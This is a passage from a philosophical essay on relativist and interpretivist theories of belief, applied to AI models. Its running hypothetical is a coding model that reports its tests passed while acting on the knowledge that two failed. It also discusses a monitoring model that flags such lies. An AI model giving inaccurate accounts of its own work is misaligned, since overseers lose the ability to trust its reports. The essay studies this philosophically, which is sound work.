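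The model's own account would have no special authority. Curry says that the parishioner has one belief relative to the priest, another relative to the deacon and a third relative to herself. She may have evidence about her thoughts and feelings that the two men lack, but this doesn't make them wrong. Similarly, a later statement from the coding model that it had honestly thought the tests passed would be at most a third attribution alongside C's and D's.

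Although a judgement can be mistaken on this view, a conception can't be, which could benefit some people. A developer might think that an AI model believes whatever its latest report states. By that conception, the developer's models never lie. Curry has two replies. The first is that this isn't a conception of belief, because to believe something is to take the world to be a certain way. That is plausible, but it sets a limit on acceptable conceptions that applies to every interpreter. The second is that people revise conceptions that serve them badly, but this one serves the developer well, so the developer has no such reason to revise it.

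### Community standards and stereotypes

Mölder would deal with the developer by appealing to the community. For him, an ascription is canonical, and so true, only if it respects the evidence and isn't a whim. According to Curry, Mölder also requires it to fit how ordinary people interpret one another, so that competent members of the community have no good objection to it. If two incompatible ascriptions both seem to qualify, the interpreters should look for further revisions. C and D would have no new facts about the model, so they could decide what to revise only by looking to the community's practice.

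Curry objects that a community's conception of belief is only an abstraction from its members' conceptions. People have good reasons to think as their neighbours do, such as being understood, but he doesn't think attributions based on an unusual conception are any less true. Mölder could reply that a speaker's own conception doesn't usually determine whether they use a shared word correctly. For example, someone who calls a pebble a boulder is mistaken, even if they sincerely conceive of boulders as small.

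The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel offers a third version, in which the standard is a stereotype, the set of dispositions that people associate with a belief. His *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* compares beliefs to personality traits. Being an extravert is just being disposed to act, think and feel as extraverts do, whatever the brain is like. Similarly, someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will say so if asked, won't normally wear them, and will feel revolted at the sight.

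Curry's view grew out of Schwitzgebel's. He notes that Schwitzgebel (2002) wrote as if each belief had a single stereotype, while admitting that this wasn't strictly true, and mentioned only in a footnote that the view might lead to relativism. In *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism* (2023), Curry also argues that stereotypes need interpreters, because the dispositions that go with a belief are so varied that only an interpreter's conception groups them together. He concludes that beliefs couldn't exist without interpreters. A theorist could say instead that a single inner state produces all the dispositions, but would then be identifying the belief with that state.

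Schwitzgebel introduces the term "belief*" for AI systems, which works much like Chalmers's quasi-belief. Belief* leaves out the conscious experiences included in Schwitzgebel's stereotype for ordinary belief, so people can use the term without deciding whether a machine is conscious. He lists conditions for a language model to believe* something, and the coding model meets only some of them for believing* that two tests failed.

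| The language model… | The coding model |
|---|---|
| consistently states the claim when asked directly | Yes, it names both tests |
| often states the claim when it is relevant to other things it is writing | Not when planning further work |
| rarely denies the claim or professes ignorance of it | Its report denied it |
| usually draws obvious conclusions from the claim when they matter | No, it builds on the repaired code |
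| keeps these dispositions unless it gets new evidence | Unknown |

Schwitzgebel treats mixed cases like this as in between believing and not believing, so neither C nor D should give a simple yes or no. This is a sensible description of the coding model. But the conditions on the list have no stated weights, and he adds that an attribution only needs to be good enough "for the purposes at hand". D could then say that the model believes* two tests failed when the purpose is to find out which tests need attention, and C could deny it when the purpose is to predict the model's plans.

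In March 2025 Schwitzgebel thought that language models were too inconsistent to have beliefs* on most subjects. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, then listed the elements and concluded that the answer was cobalt. That model is now long out of date. The coding model raises a different problem, because its answers are stable but don't match what it relies on.

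### Whose practice counts for AI

Schwitzgebel predicts that people will talk about AI in whatever way is convenient. He imagines a nursing robot that leaves a patient's pills in a drawer. Someone moves them while the robot is away, and at pill time it goes to the drawer. The natural explanation is that it thinks the pills are still there. He expects people to drop the asterisk in "belief*" because it is too much trouble, until the ordinary meaning of "belief" includes what such robots have. If he is right, everyday users will do most to set the standard for what counts as belief.

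But users, developers and researchers want different things from an attribution. A user who asks a model questions mainly needs to know what it will answer, which favours D's standard. A developer who gives an agent long tasks has more use for C's, because the agent's plans matter more than its replies. A researcher who studies deception needs to compare the two. A standard like Mölder's is hard to apply until these groups develop a common practice, and until then it is unclear which of them an outsider should defer to.

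Theorists also disagree. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that even when philosophers agree about what language models do, they disagree about whether the models take part in language, because each theory adds its own requirements. One theory requires intentions to communicate, and another requires causal links to the things spoken about. Leighton suggests starting from what the theories share and adding a requirement only when a purpose needs it. This advice would help with belief too, but the theories share less than Leighton thinks. Leighton's starting point includes the claim that language models have no mental states, which Cappelen and Dever reject.

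This situation is less of a problem for Curry's relativism because it doesn't require a community to agree on anything. Curry thinks social pressures keep human interpreters from clashing. Those pressures also make the people they interpret more alike and easier to understand, which philosophers call mindshaping. Developers could do something similar by training AI models to act on what they say. C and D would then usually reach the same verdict without either changing their standard.

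### Whether C and D still disagree

If D means that the model believes, relative to D's conception, that two tests failed, and C denies this only relative to C's, they aren't contradicting each other about what the model believes. Curry accepts this, and thinks the remaining question is the practical one of which conception they ought to use. The answer could matter a great deal for the coding model, since the developer's choice of remedy depends on whether the model counts as dishonest.

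Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, uses a famous photograph of a dress to show that people can argue fiercely when both sides are right. About 60 per cent of people see the dress as white and gold, and about 30 per cent see it as blue and black. Curry holds that the dress in the picture really is white and gold for the first group and blue and black for the second. But nearly everyone sees the actual garment as blue and black in ordinary daylight, so someone who was arguing about the garment could accept that they had been wrong.

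His comparison between species is more convincing. Red mason bees detect ultraviolet light but not the long wavelengths that people see as red, and a crocus that looks purple to people probably looks yellowish to bees. No standard shared by both species makes either of them wrong. But people and bees never have to agree about crocuses, whereas people deciding together whether to keep using a coding model do have to agree.

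Curry also points out that interpreters can construct a conception of a new belief on the spot, whereas nobody can learn to see a new colour. D could adopt C's conception right away, which makes the conception look more like a definition than a way of seeing, and so makes the dispute look merely verbal again. A relativist can answer that people mostly acquire their conceptions through upbringing and social pressure rather than choosing them. This is true of how we interpret one another, but less so of how engineers interpret AI models, because the engineers are still deciding what to count as belief. Curry says that the comparison with colour only illustrates his view and isn't part of the argument for it.

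### What a relative belief can explain

People attribute beliefs partly to explain behaviour. A belief that exists only relative to D may seem unable to explain what the coding model does, because the model would behave the same way if D had never heard of it.

Curry, in *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, replies by comparing belief to poison. Poisons share no chemical property, and a substance is poisonous only relative to organisms it can harm. Even so, it is very useful to know that something is poison before drinking it. He also imagines Alicja, who bets on how her friends Jan and Lena will bet on a football match. She expects them to back Poland because she thinks they believe that Poland will qualify for the World Cup. Her prediction will be much more accurate if they really believe this, so her success depends on their belief and not only on her attributing it to them.

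Poslajko accepts that beliefs exist but denies that they form a natural kind, a category whose members are similar enough to support generalisations. As Curry reports, Poslajko compares belief with race. Facts about the people who classify others by race might explain a lot, even if the people they classify had nothing important in common. Curry replies that attributions of belief are often true, and that their truth affects what interpreters can achieve. In *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, Poslajko criticises Curry's proposal that beliefs are socially constructed natural kinds.

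The comparison with poison isn't exact. Poison is defined by its effects on organisms, and we use it to explain those effects, but a belief is supposed to explain what the believer does, which the interpreter usually only observes. The relativist's best answer is that the believer's dispositions explain the behavior, while the interpreter's conception determines which dispositions count as the belief. Schwitzgebel notes that we often explain things by dispositions, as when we say that a glass broke because it was fragile. Mölder likewise thinks that a belief can be relevant to an action without producing it, because a successful explanation by belief indicates that some process in the brain produced the action.

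This rescues the explanations, but the relativity plays very little part in them. Alicja wins her bet because of how Jan and Lena are disposed to behave, and they have those dispositions whoever interprets them. The coding model's tendency to name the failed tests explains its answers, and its reliance on the repaired code explains its plans. C and D can each use both explanations. The only thing relative to an interpreter is which of the two tendencies is called the model's belief about whether the two tests failed or passed.

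Relativists also have to explain how believers could have existed before interpreters, since our ancestors presumably needed beliefs to develop the ability to interpret. Curry replies that we are applying our own conceptions when we imagine these ancestors as having beliefs, and that without those conceptions we can just as easily imagine creatures that only had dispositions. Similarly, an AI model can have beliefs while nobody is watching it, provided that some interpreter has a conception that its dispositions fit. Poslajko finds this dependence much less obvious for belief than for Curry's other example, being nutritious. The idea of nutrition includes an organism that the food nourishes, but the idea of belief doesn't clearly include an interpreter.

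### The regress

On Curry's view, the coding model has a belief relative to D only because D has a conception of that belief. But having a conception seems to be a mental state too. If D has it only relative to another interpreter, that interpreter also needs a conception, and so on without end. The chain could instead form a loop, with C interpreting D and D interpreting C. Neither arrangement explains how anyone came to have a conception in the first place, though this doesn't make any particular attribution false. Poslajko mentions that Uriah Kriegel has accused interpretationism of being circular.

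Curry can stop the chain with his distinction between attitudes of belief and cognitive states of belief. Attitudes are what people attribute to one another in everyday life, and they are relative to interpreters. Cognitive states are the working parts that some scientists posit inside a mind to explain how it operates. If D's conception is a cognitive state, D can have it without anybody interpreting D. In a footnote, Curry admits that he assumes interpreters can represent things, and that this postpones explaining how they do it.

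This solution requires Curry to limit a possibility he leaves open elsewhere, that cognitive states are themselves relative to the scientists who study them. The states that make up an interpreter's conception can't be relative in this way, or the regress will start again. And if D's brain can represent things without an interpreter, perhaps the coding model's network can too. A representationalist will say that those representations are the model's real beliefs. Curry can answer that they aren't what people ordinarily attribute when they talk about belief. But the developer who wants to know whether the model lied may still be more interested in those representations than in anyone's conception of the model.

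The problem is worse when the interpreter is another AI. Suppose a company uses a monitoring model to read the coding model's transcripts and flag lies. When asked, the monitor answers that a model believes whatever it says in answer to direct questions, but it flags a statement as a lie when the statement conflicts with what the model relies on when it acts. D judges the monitor by its answers and concludes that it shares D's conception of belief, while C judges it by its actions and concludes that it shares C's. So what the coding model believes relative to the monitor depends in turn on whether C or D is interpreting the monitor.

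The same thing could happen with a human monitor, but people agree that other people have conceptions of belief. Curry doesn't restrict interpretation to humans. He suggests that if chimpanzees attribute beliefs, they probably don't think of a believer as someone who would agree to a sentence, and that they may be right by their own conception. An AI monitor could likewise be an interpreter with an unusual conception. But Curry could stop the regress there only if the monitor had inner states that represent things without anyone's interpretation, and whether AI models have such states is disputed.

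A relativist could avoid this question by making belief relative to a procedure. Engineers might set the monitor to flag a report whenever it contradicts the model's answer to a follow-up question. They could write this rule down and apply it themselves, whether or not the monitor has a mind. This would stop the regress, but it would also remove the need for an actual interpreter, which is central to Curry's view.

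Mölder cannot take this way out, because he thinks that interpreting someone takes a skill that nobody can state in full. He contrasts beliefs with boulders. Once people agree that a boulder is a rock more than 25.6 centimetres across, they only have to measure a rock to apply the word, but an interpreter has to fit together the evidence about a believer afresh each time. A monitor that learned from examples may be more like his interpreter than like a written rule, because its engineers may be unable to say what standard it has learned.
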